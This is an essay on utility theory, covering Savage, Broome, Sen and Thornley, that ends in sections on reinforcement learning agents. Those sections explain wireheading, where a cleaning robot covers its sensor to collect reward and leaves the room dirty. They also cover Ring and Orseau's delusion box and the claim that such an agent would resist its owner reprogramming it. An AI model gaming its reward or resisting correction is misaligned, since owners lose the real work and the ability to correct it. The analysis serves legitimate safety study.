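This works only if the description of each outcome includes everything the father cares about. If an economist recorded only what the father would experience, A and D would have the same description. Any utility function over those descriptions would then assign A and D the same utility, wrongly implying that he is indifferent between them. The error would come from what the economist left out of the descriptions, rather than from the use of a utility function.

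Savage's definition of an outcome, which he calls a "consequence", is broad enough to avoid this. A consequence can involve money, health, the well-being of others, the will of God or anything else that might concern the person. He also suggests calling consequences "states of the person", but he means more than states of mind, since his examples include other people's well-being.

In principle, an outcome covers everything that will ever happen. Savage thought it ridiculous to expect anyone to plan on that scale, when people can't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. They have to reason about what he called "small worlds", simplified situations that leave most things out. The father's four outcomes make up a small world. His 0.8 for A may include the hope that a thriving daughter will one day have children of her own, although grandchildren aren't listed in the table.

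In a small world, an outcome's utility may mix what a person wants for itself with what he wants for its consequences. This mixing disappears when each outcome describes the whole future. In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who cures his sister's pneumonia, after which a black hole swallows the Earth. Yudkowsky treats the recovery and the black hole as parts of one outcome with one utility. Penicillin's value as a means to her recovery comes from the probabilities that connect giving her the drug with the possible outcomes, and is not part of *U*.

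### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have stated probabilities, such as 80 per cent. In ordinary life, nobody tells a father the probability that the family taking in his daughter is kind. Savage therefore started with acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. In his example, a man finishing an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl gives him a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and wastes the other five if it is rotten.

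Savage derived both a person's utility function and their probabilities from conditions on their preferences between acts. His "sure-thing principle" serves much the same purpose as von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. If two acts have the same consequences in some states, a preference between them should depend only on their consequences in the other states. *On rereading Savage* (2021) presents his system as a culmination of the subjective theory of probability, in which probabilities are a person's degrees of belief. Savage's postulates look quite different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but imply them, so his utility function has the same freedom of scale and is no more closely connected with happiness.

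Ramsey's earlier method makes it easier to see how preferences can reveal beliefs. He began with a proposition whose truth does not matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose the father prefers C to D, but doesn't mind whether he gets C on heads and D on tails or the other way round. Then his degree of belief that the coin will land heads is one half. Ramsey used bets on such a proposition to compare differences in value and build a utility scale, which he then used to measure other beliefs.

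For example, suppose the father can leave his daughter with a family he does not know. If they are kind, the result will be A, and if they are cruel, it will be D. If he is indifferent between leaving her there and getting B for certain, his degree of belief that the family is kind is

(*U*(B) − *U*(D)) / (*U*(A) − *U*(D)) = 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375

His own happiness could not have provided the scale for this measurement, because he will feel the same in A as in D and the denominator of the fraction would have been zero.

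### Wanting to know, and not wanting to

The father's situation is artificial, but people can decide in advance whether to learn something painful in real life too. In *Utility*, the economist David Friedman considers whether patients would want to know that they are dying. Their last months would be more pleasant if they didn't know, yet Friedman thinks many people would tell their doctors to inform them. They have projects to finish, things to say to their families, and arrangements to make for the people they will leave behind. One of Friedman's friends spent much of his last few months putting a cluttered house in order for his wife.

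Savage describes a patient with the opposite preference. He already has the best medical care, so knowing his prognosis would not improve his treatment. He can live fairly cheerfully with the fear that he may die soon, but certainty would make the rest of his life agony. Savage thinks we might praise him for choosing not to find out. Both patients can be maximising expected utility. For Savage's patient, the agony outweighs anything he would gain from knowing. Friedman's patient accepts being less happy so that he can say goodbye and leave his affairs in order.

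### The history of a word

Utility theory can represent both patients, yet many people still take it to be about happiness. Broome (1991), in *Utility*, blames the word itself. "Utility" ordinarily means usefulness, but Bentham narrowed it to a tendency to produce happiness. In the 1870s the economist W. S. Jevons quoted Bentham's definition as a perfect statement of what economists meant by the word.

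Later economists shifted the meaning of "utility" from the tendency to produce good to the good produced, so a person's utility came to mean her own good rather than her usefulness to others. Broome observes that when economists began using the word for a function that represents preferences, they also kept using it to mean a person's good.

In 1975 the eminent economist John Harsanyi argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's function had a legitimate place in ethics. He wrote that it did more than describe someone's attitude to risk because, "as its name shows, it is a utility function", and so it indicated how much importance the person gave to various goals. Broome replies that Harsanyi mistook economists' jargon for ordinary English, but thinks Harsanyi's own work contained a better argument.

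Savage noticed a related problem, that von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken a word already used for any function that ranks outcomes and applied it to their much more restricted kind. He judged this a tactical mistake "of no long-range importance", but the ambiguity persisted. Broome points out that as late as 2009 the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used "utility" for how well a person's life is going, while also assuming that it behaves like von Neumann and Morgenstern's function.

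### What the reply leaves unexplained

Under this reply, *U* is not happiness, so critics can still say that people value other things. A person with higher *U* is also no longer guaranteed to be better off. Broome gives the example of brushing his teeth. He prefers thorough brushing to a quick swish because he believes it is good for his teeth, but his dentist has hinted that thorough brushing wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him. His preference would then rest on a factual mistake, but the father may understand his own choice perfectly and still be worse off for having made it.

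Schwarz points out that if someone like the father is at fault for neglecting his own interests, the fault is in his goals and not in how he acts on them. Defining utility as pleasure would wrongly imply that he had failed to choose the best means to his ends. Representing a person's goals with a utility function also doesn't mean endorsing them. If an abusive partner has manipulated a woman into wanting only to please him, she may act exactly as her utility function requires, and we can still say that she ought to want something else.

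*U* also doesn't explain why the father cares about his daughter. An older kind of utility theory did try to explain choices. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli discussed a pauper with a lottery ticket that was equally likely to win 20,000 ducats or nothing. He argued that it would be sensible to sell the ticket for 9,000, because people maximise their expected benefit, not their expected money, and each extra ducat benefits them less. Bernoulli started from the benefit and used it to explain the choice. Savage found it "mystical" to talk about such a quantity apart from probability, and doubly so to assume that it governed people's gambles.

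Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the mystery by starting with preferences and deriving the utilities from them. The father's *U*(A) is 0.8 because he is indifferent at 80 per cent, so it would be circular to use *U*(A) to explain his indifference. The numbers would be the same whether he acts from love, from duty or because of a promise to the girl's mother.

A thoroughly selfish father could satisfy the axioms too. He would give C and B a utility of 1 and A and D a utility of 0, and he would choose B over the coin toss. The theorem doesn't show which father is more like real people, so the dispute about psychological hedonism still depends on evidence such as Batson's experiments. Schwarz is content to leave the factors behind motivation to psychologists and neuroscientists. If there turned out to be 23 of them in an intricate network, he would represent the whole network with one utility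 function.

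## Does defining utility by preference make it empty?

A utility function that can represent any combination of motives may seem empty. If a person's utility is whatever her choices maximise, no choice could show that she was maximising anything else. The economist Amartya Sen made this objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". He argued that, under the economists' definition, egoists, altruists and political militants all maximise their own utility as long as they choose consistently.

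A hedonist who explains each kind act by thinking up a new pleasure protects his theory from evidence in much the same way. Defenders of utility functions gave up the link with happiness to answer the objection. That would not have been worth doing if it left them with only a claim that nothing could contradict.

### How to rescue any choice

Even inconsistent choices can be made to fit. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a case that Sen published in 1993. A friend offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. Given an orange and a big apple, the guest takes the big apple. Given an orange and a small apple, she takes the orange. But given the two apples, she politely takes the small one. No utility function over pieces of fruit fits all three choices, because it would need

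*U*(big apple) > *U*(orange) > *U*(small apple) > *U*(big apple)

The natural fix is to include manners in the outcomes. Suppose she values a big apple at 3, an orange at 2 and a small apple at 1, but taking the big apple and leaving her friend the small one lowers her utility by 4. When she chooses between the two apples, the big one is worth −1 to her and the small one 1, so she takes the small one. She still chooses the big apple over the orange and the orange over the small apple, so one utility function now fits all three choices.

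This is a sensible description of a polite guest, but the same method can also give a utility function to someone who chooses for no reason at all. We can label every option with its alternatives, so that "an orange instead of a pear" and "an orange instead of a plum" count as different outcomes, then assign 1 to each labelled option she takes and 0 to each one she leaves. Her choices can never conflict, because no labelled option appears in two different choices. If she chooses differently from the same pair on another day, we can add the date to the label.

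The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a version of this argument for artificial agents in 2018. An agent's policy is a rule that determines what it does after each possible history of the world. Whatever the policy is, let

*U*(history, action) = 1 if the policy takes that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a robot only twitches, and a utility function gives it 1 point for each step at which it does so. Over a hundred steps it scores 100, and any other behaviour would score 99 or less, so the robot maximises this function. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the argument that maximising a utility function does not show that a system has goals, because all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is aimed at a goal.

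Nobody could use the robot's function to predict what the robot will do, because they would have to know that already to write the function down. The father's utilities in the previous section were more useful, because two of his answers about gambles were enough to predict that he would take a coin toss between A and D over B for certain. He could have proved that prediction wrong by choosing B.

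### Choices that no utility function allows

Once the outcomes are fixed, the axioms do rule some choices out. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the most famous example in 1953. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, and two separate choices between prizes:

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
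| Second choice, safer option | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, riskier option | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $1 million at 1, and let *x* be the utility of $5 million. Then the first choice requires

1 > 0.89 + 0.10*x*, so *x* < 1.1

and the second requires

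0.10*x* > 0.11, so *x* > 1.1

No value of *x* satisfies both, whether the person wants the money for herself, for famine relief or for anything else. As the table shows, the 89 tickets pay the same under both options in each choice, and the other 11 tickets offer the same prizes in the second choice as in the first. Independence, or Savage's sure-thing principle, therefore requires her to choose the same way both times.

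Savage made the usual pair of choices when he first saw a version of the problem. After setting out the tickets as in the table, he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error. He had learned something about his preferences from his axioms that he was willing to act on, and he could not have learned it from an empty theory.

Someone who sticks with the usual choices can instead make both fit by redescribing the outcomes. Perhaps winning nothing is much worse after turning down a certain million than it would be otherwise. If it then has a utility of −5 and *x* is 1.5, the risky option in the first choice is worth 0.89 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.99, slightly less than the certain million. In the second choice, the riskier option is worth 0.15 against 0.11.

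Regret is a better explanation than a label listing the available options, because it could be shown to be wrong. If she is trying to avoid the feeling of regret, she should take the risky option when she knows she will forget that the certain million was on offer. If she still refuses, either the feeling was not what mattered to her or her preferences do violate independence.

Like independence, completeness rules out preferences that people seem to have, though the post *On The Independence Axiom* treats independence as the controversial axiom and the other three, including completeness, as relatively uncontroversial. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar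 to one of two equal pots of money would make her prefer that pot. But she may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

A woman might have no preference between an egg and an album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, even though she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. No utility function represents these preferences. The egg with the dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone, but if having no preference meant equal utility, both would have to have the same utility as the album.

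The father could have a gap like this too. If asked what chance of C would be exactly as good as A, he might be sure that 60 per cent was too low and 95 per cent was high enough, but have no answer for the chances in between. That would be a difficulty for a utility function, and it would arise because his daughter's life is hard to compare with his own peace of mind. It would not show that values other than happiness are the problem, because someone might find two kinds of happiness equally hard to compare.

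### When are two outcomes the same?

Regret and politeness seem like good reasons to split one outcome into two, but a date on an orange doesn't. Broome asked what makes the difference. In his example, as Mamou reconstructs it, Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But when offered a choice between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, so his preferences form a circle.

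Maurice says they don't. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is pleasant, but staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering makes him look like a coward. With home split in two, his preferences run in a line:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

Broome worried that if people can always split outcomes this way, transitivity forbids nothing. He suggested two possible limits. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets people split outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes unless the difference gives them a rational reason for a preference. Under either limit, Maurice's preferences are irrational if avoiding the look of cowardice is no reason to prefer anything.

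Both limits are a problem for followers of the philosopher David Hume, who thought it was not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to scratching one's finger. Moderate Humeans hold that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another. Broome argued that they cannot keep this position, because consistency no longer constrains what anyone does if people can split outcomes freely, and accepting his limits means calling some preferences irrational in themselves.

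The philosopher James Dreier tried to save the moderate position in 1996 by asking what Maurice cares about. Maurice's preferences are irrational if he had not noticed that they form a circle, or had noticed and not cared, but they are fine if he really minds how it looks to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. Maurice can imagine that choice but can never face it, because if mountaineering were available, staying at home would no longer be staying at home instead of Rome.

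Mamou finds a case that this test misses. Mauricette makes the same three choices, but for her it is Rome that changes. She loves skiing and she loves the city, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences are

Rome instead of mountaineering > mountaineering > home > Rome instead of home

so nothing about her suggests that she would pass a test about home. Dreier could ask about every outcome that might change, but Mamou thinks this would demand far too many imaginary comparisons. He concludes that decision theory presupposes a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent, and cannot judge whether the description is legitimate.

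Dreier's question is still the right one for anyone trying to find out what people value, and real choices can help answer it as well as imaginary ones. If Maurice fears looking like a coward, he should be happy to stay at home when nobody knows about the mountaineering trip. Batson used the same method to separate concern for a victim from the wish to escape distress. Someone who treats outcomes as different only to keep preferences consistent can't point to further choices like these.

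Fairness is a harder case. A mother has one treat and two children, Ann and Ben. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but she strictly prefers to toss a coin. If giving the treat to either child has a utility of 1, the toss is also worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so this calculation gives her no reason to prefer it. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces the example to the economists Peter Diamond, in 1967, and Mark Machina, in 1989, and argues that even very weak concerns for this kind of fairness conflict with independence. Bradley and Stefansson consider such preferences as significant as the better-known violations of independence that come from dislike of risk.

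The mother can reply that "Ben gets it after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "Ben gets it because I picked him". If the first is worth 1.2 and the second 1, she maximises expected utility by tossing. Her reply should satisfy both Broome and Dreier, because fairness is a good reason to distinguish the outcomes and she cares about it.

But the mother's new outcomes make utility harder to measure. The all-powerful being could offer the father A for certain, whereas nobody can offer the mother "Ben gets it after a fair toss" for certain, since a toss bound to favour Ben would not be fair. Her utility for this outcome therefore has to be based partly on comparisons she could never face as choices. The more of a situation an outcome includes, the fewer observable choices there are for measuring its utility.

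### Sympathy and commitment

In "Rational Fools," Sen argued against the idea that one ranking could describe both what a person chooses and what is good for her. He distinguished two reasons for helping others. If knowing about torture makes someone feel sick and she tries to stop it, she acts from sympathy, because her welfare depends on what happens to the victims. If it makes her feel no worse, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to act, her reason is commitment. Sympathy works through a person's happiness, *h*, but commitment can lead her to choose something that makes her worse off, as when a woman turns down doubled happiness to save five strangers she would have forgotten.

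Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and he says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because that is the apple he got. Sen answers that this would be true if the first boy would have taken the small apple from sympathy, since he would then have been glad to see his friend enjoy the large one. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small one from commitment, and been worse off for it.

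An economist could treat commitment as one more preference. On this view, the first boy gives the highest utility to choosing politely, less to getting the large apple rudely, and the least to losing it to someone with no manners. Schwarz points out that a person has to make a single choice and so has to weigh all her reasons somehow, which supports this view. If her preference is her ranking after she has considered everything, commitment has already helped to determine it.

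Some commitments, however, look less like goals to promote. Suppose a woman has promised to keep a secret, and by breaking her promise she could prevent five other people from breaking theirs. If *U* fell only as the total number of broken promises rose, she should tell. Many people would still keep the secret. A function can represent this choice by adding a special penalty for promises that *she* breaks, and she would pass Dreier's test because she does care who breaks them. But the function doesn't show whether she keeps her word because she wants to or because she thinks her wants are irrelevant.

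Sen thought this was too much to leave out. He proposed that people also rank their possible preference rankings. A smoker, for example, may wish he had preferences that led him not to smoke. This second ranking compares sets of preferences rather than outcomes, and we could not infer it from even a complete record of his choices. Those choices may still have a utility function, but Sen showed that such a function leaves out much of what we want to know about a person, including how his choices relate to his own welfare.

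### When choosing is part of the outcome

The boy with the small apple cared who had made the choice. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that when people care who chooses, there may be no series of choices that reveals what is best for them. Their example is Norma, who must divide money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, but she would love someone else to make the decision and give her everything.

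She can't reveal this wish by choosing. If we offer to let a third party decide, and she knows he will give her everything, she will feel just as responsible for accepting the offer. So she will turn it down and split the money herself.

Bernheim and colleagues write the utility of getting *x* from a set of options *X* as

*U*(*X*, *x*) = *u*(*x*) − [highest *v* in *X* − *v*(*x*)]

where *u* is how much she wants the result for itself and *v* is how virtuous it is. The part in brackets is her guilt at not choosing the most virtuous option. Suppose Norma's *u* is 10 for keeping everything and 6 for an equal split, while *v* is 0 and 5. Compare her with Clara, who feels no guilt but actually likes sharing, so that her *u* is 10 for keeping everything and 11 for splitting:

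| | Norma | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything by her own choice | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 |
| Splits equally by her own choice | 6 | 11 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 10 | 10 |
| Someone else imposes an equal split | 6 | 11 |

Both women always maximise *u* + *v*, which is 10 for keeping all the money and 11 for splitting it. They therefore split it whenever they can, and an observer couldn't tell them apart by their choices alone. Yet a government that wanted to please them would have to treat them differently. Norma isn't acting from sympathy as Sen described it, because she doesn't mind her friend going without. She isn't a clear case of commitment either, because splitting the money spares her a painful feeling.

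To avoid this problem, Bernheim and colleagues redefine the options people choose between as bundles of mental states, such as guilt, pride and satisfaction with the money. In an online experiment, 2,740 people divided money with a partner, had a computer divide it for them, or could opt out of dividing it. They reported how they expected each option to make them feel. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feeling, then applied those weights to the feelings people expected when the computer decided.

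Participants expected to be better off when the computer imposed a division of money than when they chose the same division themselves. This was true even of the more equal divisions. People expected to feel prouder if they chose an equal division, but happier and more satisfied if it was imposed. The gap between imposed and chosen divisions was larger for unequal ones, as one would expect if people feel guilty about choosing them. Choices therefore exaggerated how much people gained from equal divisions, sometimes enough to suggest that they would rather have an equal division imposed on them when they would actually have preferred an unequal one.

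Utility is not empty under this method, because the weights that people give to guilt or pride in one kind of decision must predict their choices in another, and might fail to. Bernheim and colleagues report that the relationship between feelings and choices was stable, including in games where people could opt out. They also found that other feelings helped to predict choices even after they accounted for expected happiness and satisfaction, and that measurement error did not explain this.

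But the method gets its content by assuming that only mental states matter to a person's welfare. The father feels the same in A, where his daughter thrives, as in D, where she suffers, so the method would have to rate them equally good for him. A hedonist about well-being would accept that rating, but it would misdescribe what the father *prefers*, because he would give up a great deal to get A instead of D.

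### Is utility a real quantity in the mind?

Norma and Clara always make the same choices but want different things, which is a problem for the view that preferences are just patterns of choice. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2016) distinguishes a mentalistic view of utility, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, from a behaviouristic view, on which they only represent a person's preferences. Philosophers usually favour the mentalistic view and economists the behaviouristic one.

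The objection that utility is empty is strongest against the behaviourist view, which holds that utility only redescribes what an agent does. On that view, the twitching robot has as good a utility function as anyone. A mentalist can deny that the robot maximises utility, because nothing inside it corresponds to wanting one thing more than another. For the mentalist, "she maximises expected utility" is a claim about her mental states, and it could be false even if all her choices fitted it.

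Okasha thinks that the mentalistic view is better for describing how people behave, but that the behaviouristic view is indispensable for saying how they *should* choose. The freedom of scale discussed by Arrow suggests why. Suppose the strength of a person's desire for an outcome is a real quantity *w*, which scientists could one day measure in her brain. The axioms guarantee that her preferences follow the expected value of some function, but not that the function is *w*. She would also satisfy them by maximising the expected value of √*w*, so the axioms alone give her no reason to maximise the expected value of *w*. If *U* is instead defined as whatever function represents her preferences, then satisfying the axioms already means maximising the expected value of *U*.

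Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by ordinary beliefs and desires should join economists in defining the preferences in their models by behaviour. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, examines recent philosophical defences of the idea that choices reveal preferences and rejects them all. The reply to the original objection works under either view, because neither requires the father's utility to measure how happy he is. A mentalist can say that he really wants his daughter to thrive more than he wants peace of mind, and a behaviourist can say that this is how he chooses.

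### Must a capable agent have a utility function?

Some AI researchers argue that an advanced artificial agent would have to behave as if it had a utility function, because otherwise it would keep defeating itself. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes this case with the example of someone whose preferences between cities go in a circle, so that he wastes time taking taxis from one to the next. The argument does not determine which city he should prefer. Three cities can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and any of these rankings would stop him from going in circles.

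Shah's robot shows that this argument works only if the passenger cares about where he ends up, which the axioms don't require. If he simply enjoys riding round the bay in taxis, he loses nothing he cares about.

Supporters of the argument often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent can be exploited unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Exploitation does not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. The Dutch book arguments show that somebody could offer an agent a set of bets that was certain to lose it money, but only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and they place no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that no other policy beats in every respect, assumes that preferences are complete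 and transitive.

The remaining direct argument is that an agent with incomplete preferences will make trades that leave her worse off. Suppose the woman with the preferential gap has the egg and the dollar. She swaps them for the wedding album, since she does not prefer them to the album. Then she swaps the album for the egg alone, since she does not prefer the album to the egg. She has lost a dollar, although she knew about both offers in advance.

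Thornley replies that nothing forced her to make the second swap. She could follow a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she would keep the album. If she knows what offers are coming, can plan ahead and has no circular preferences, the policy never requires her to choose something she likes less. It also protects her from all exploitation of this kind. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published similar arguments for all four axioms in 2022. His arguments for the other three rely on completeness, so Thornley thinks they fail if completeness does.

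A comment on *There are no coherence theorems* objects that the title is plainly false, and that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of making the argument. The first objection depends partly on the definition of "coherence theorem". If the term covers any proof that avoiding some kind of loss requires some kind of consistency, the Dutch book theorems qualify. But Thornley's main claim does not depend on the title, and refuting it would require a theorem that derives all four axioms from the avoidance of loss.

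A more serious difficulty is that the woman's policy makes her act as if she had preferences that she lacks. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she will refuse to trade the album for the egg, just as someone who preferred the album would. Her preferences still have a gap, but an observer who saw only that refusal could not detect it.

Shah's critics mostly grant that the mathematics proves nothing about goals. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is a pressure towards pursuing goals, though not a guarantee. Training is one plausible source of this pressure. If developers reward an agent for results, one that goes round in circles will score badly,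 and training will tend to remove the habit. We would then expect such an agent to pursue goals because of how its developers trained it, and its goals would depend on what they rewarded.

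## How does an agent that maximises its reward signal differ from one that values states of the world?

In reinforcement learning, developers send an agent a number, called the reward, after each action, and the agent learns to act in ways that bring more reward. For example, someone who wants a robot to clean a room can connect it to a sensor that gives a reward of 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it isn't, without having to define cleaning.

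Reward seems to do for a reward-maximising agent what pleasure does for people on Bentham's account. Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that the agent follows the same logic as a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each act by the pleasure and pain it will produce. The agent judges acts by reward instead. Roff quotes a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that treats rewards as primary and values as secondary. By "values" they mean predictions of reward, which are made only to get more reward. A hedonist would similarly value friendship only as a means to pleasure.

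Bentham, however, counted everybody's pleasure, while the agent counts only its own reward. That makes it more like the self-interested person of psychological hedonism. A bigger difference is that pleasure has to be felt to exist, whereas a reward is a number that nobody has to feel. A program short enough to print on one page can maximise it without anyone supposing that the program enjoys anything.

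The behaviour of such agents is therefore no evidence about whether people are hedonists. But designers can specify exactly what an artificial agent maximises, whereas Batson had to infer what his students wanted.

### A robot, a sensor and a dirty room

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, define two agents that differ only in what they maximise. Each acts once and then receives one reward. The reinforcement-learning agent, or reward agent for short, takes the action *a* with the highest

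Expected reward of *a* = Σ *B(s|a)* × *B(r|s)* × *r*

and the utility agent takes the action with the highest

Expected utility of *a* = Σ *B(s|a)* × *u(s)*

Here *s* is a state of the world after the action, including the state of the agent's own sensors, and *r* is a reward the agent might observe. *B* stands for the agent's beliefs. *B(s|a)* is the probability the agent gives to state *s* if it takes action *a*, and *B(r|s)* is the probability it gives to observing reward *r* in state *s*. The utility function *u* assigns a number to each state. The first sum runs over all states and rewards, the second over all states. The second formula is the one for preference utility with different letters. In the first, *r* replaces happiness *h* from the formula for expected happiness.

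Suppose the robot can either clean the room, which works 90 per cent of the time, or cover its sensor, which makes the sensor pay 1 whatever the room is like. There are three possible results:

| State | Reward *r* | Utility *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean room, working sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Dirty room, working sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty room, covered sensor | 1 | 0 |

The two agents then compare these numbers:

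| | Expected reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| Cover the sensor | 1 | 0 |

The reward agent covers the sensor, while the utility agent cleans the room. Both have the same beliefs and predict that covering the sensor will leave the room dirty. But dirt affects the reward agent's calculation only through *r*, and once the sensor is covered, *r* is the same whether the room is dirty or clean.

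Better cleaning equipment would not solve the problem, because covering the sensor would earn slightly more reward even if cleaning worked 99.9 per cent of the time. A clumsier robot would be safer for the owner. A reward agent that thought it had only an 80 per cent chance of fitting the cover, and expected nothing if it failed, would clean the room. Everitt and Hutter similarly describe a chess program whose behaviour gets worse as its abilities improve, although it still maximises the same reward signal. It receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can alter its sensors to report the maximum reward.

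If the sensor's reward always equalled *u(s)*, the two formulas would give every action the same value, and nobody could tell the agents apart by watching them. The formulas differ only where the signal does not match the state of the room.

Researchers call it wireheading when an agent manipulates its own reward signal. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy takes the term from neuroscience, where it means stimulating the brain's reward centre directly. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that electrically stimulating certain regions of a rat's brain reinforces behaviour. Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for preventing wireheading in machines and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

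An agent with a utility function can still wirehead. Everitt and Hutter show that if someone defines *u(s)* as the sensor's reading in state *s*, the utility agent would cover the sensor too. The selfish father, who gave the same utility to any two outcomes in which he felt the same, also satisfied all the axioms. Everitt and Hutter say that a reward agent would enter Nozick's experience machine and a utility agent would not, but the utility agent would refuse only if its utility depended on something outside the machine. Premise 1 of the objection to utility functions treats every utility function as if it belonged to a reward agent.

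### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which other kinds of agent would deceive themselves in this way. In its thought experiment, a "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's senses and runs any program the agent gives it. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can make it replace them with anything. The agents are versions of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run.

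They assumed that the agent had explored enough to be fairly sure that the box existed, and that the rest of the world could not interfere with the box's program. They also assumed, to begin with, that nothing could damage the agent. They then compared four agents:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it rely on the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to receive the maximum reward |
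| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, preferably soon, as judged by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible descriptions of the world it can rule out | No |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the box, and let *m* be the reward it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *m* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that the agent would get the full reward of 1 if there were no box. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, once

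*P* > 1 / (2 − *m*)

A robot that expects 0.9 from honest cleaning will use the box by the time it is about 91 per cent sure that it has one. If it expects only 0.5, being 67 per cent sure is enough.

The goal-seeking agent has no reward to collect, but that doesn't make it safe, because Ring and Orseau define its goal by what it observes. A convincing picture of a clean room satisfies that goal as well as a clean room does, so the agent will program the box to show one if that is quicker than cleaning.

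The knowledge-seeking agent does not rely on the box because it can't learn about the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The agent is interested in the world outside the box only as something to learn about, so it would leave a room dirty if a dirty room held more surprises than a clean one.

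Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by arguments, not as theorems. The statement about knowledge applies to an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

They then allowed the environment to change the agent's code. A changed reward agent might stop running its program in the box, and its rewards would end. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best strategy for the reward agent is exactly the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. A robot that has covered its sensor therefore has a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it.

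### Learning a utility function from reward

A utility agent with the right utility function would clean the room, but somebody has to write that function. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed defining the function over the agent's model of its environment, so that the agent would value what it believed about the room more than the reward from its sensor. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he grants that this requires an accurate model, but points out that an agent with an inaccurate one will have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

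Everitt and Hutter argue that it is hard to define a goal such as making people happy as a function of states, especially if the agent is a neural network and its designers cannot read its internal description of the world. Giving rewards is much easier, since people only have to show how satisfied they are. To keep this advantage, they designed an agent that treats reward as *evidence* of what its designers value.

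The agent starts with several candidate utility functions and gives each a probability *C(u)*. A judge who knows the true function looks at the state and sends a reward equal to the state's true utility. The agent then rules out every candidate that gives the state a utility different from the reward it sees.

If we finish the design by letting the agent choose the action with the highest expected utility after this learning, it becomes a reward agent again. Once it has observed a reward of *r*, the only candidate utility functions left are those that assign exactly *r* to the state, so its expected utility is always *r*.

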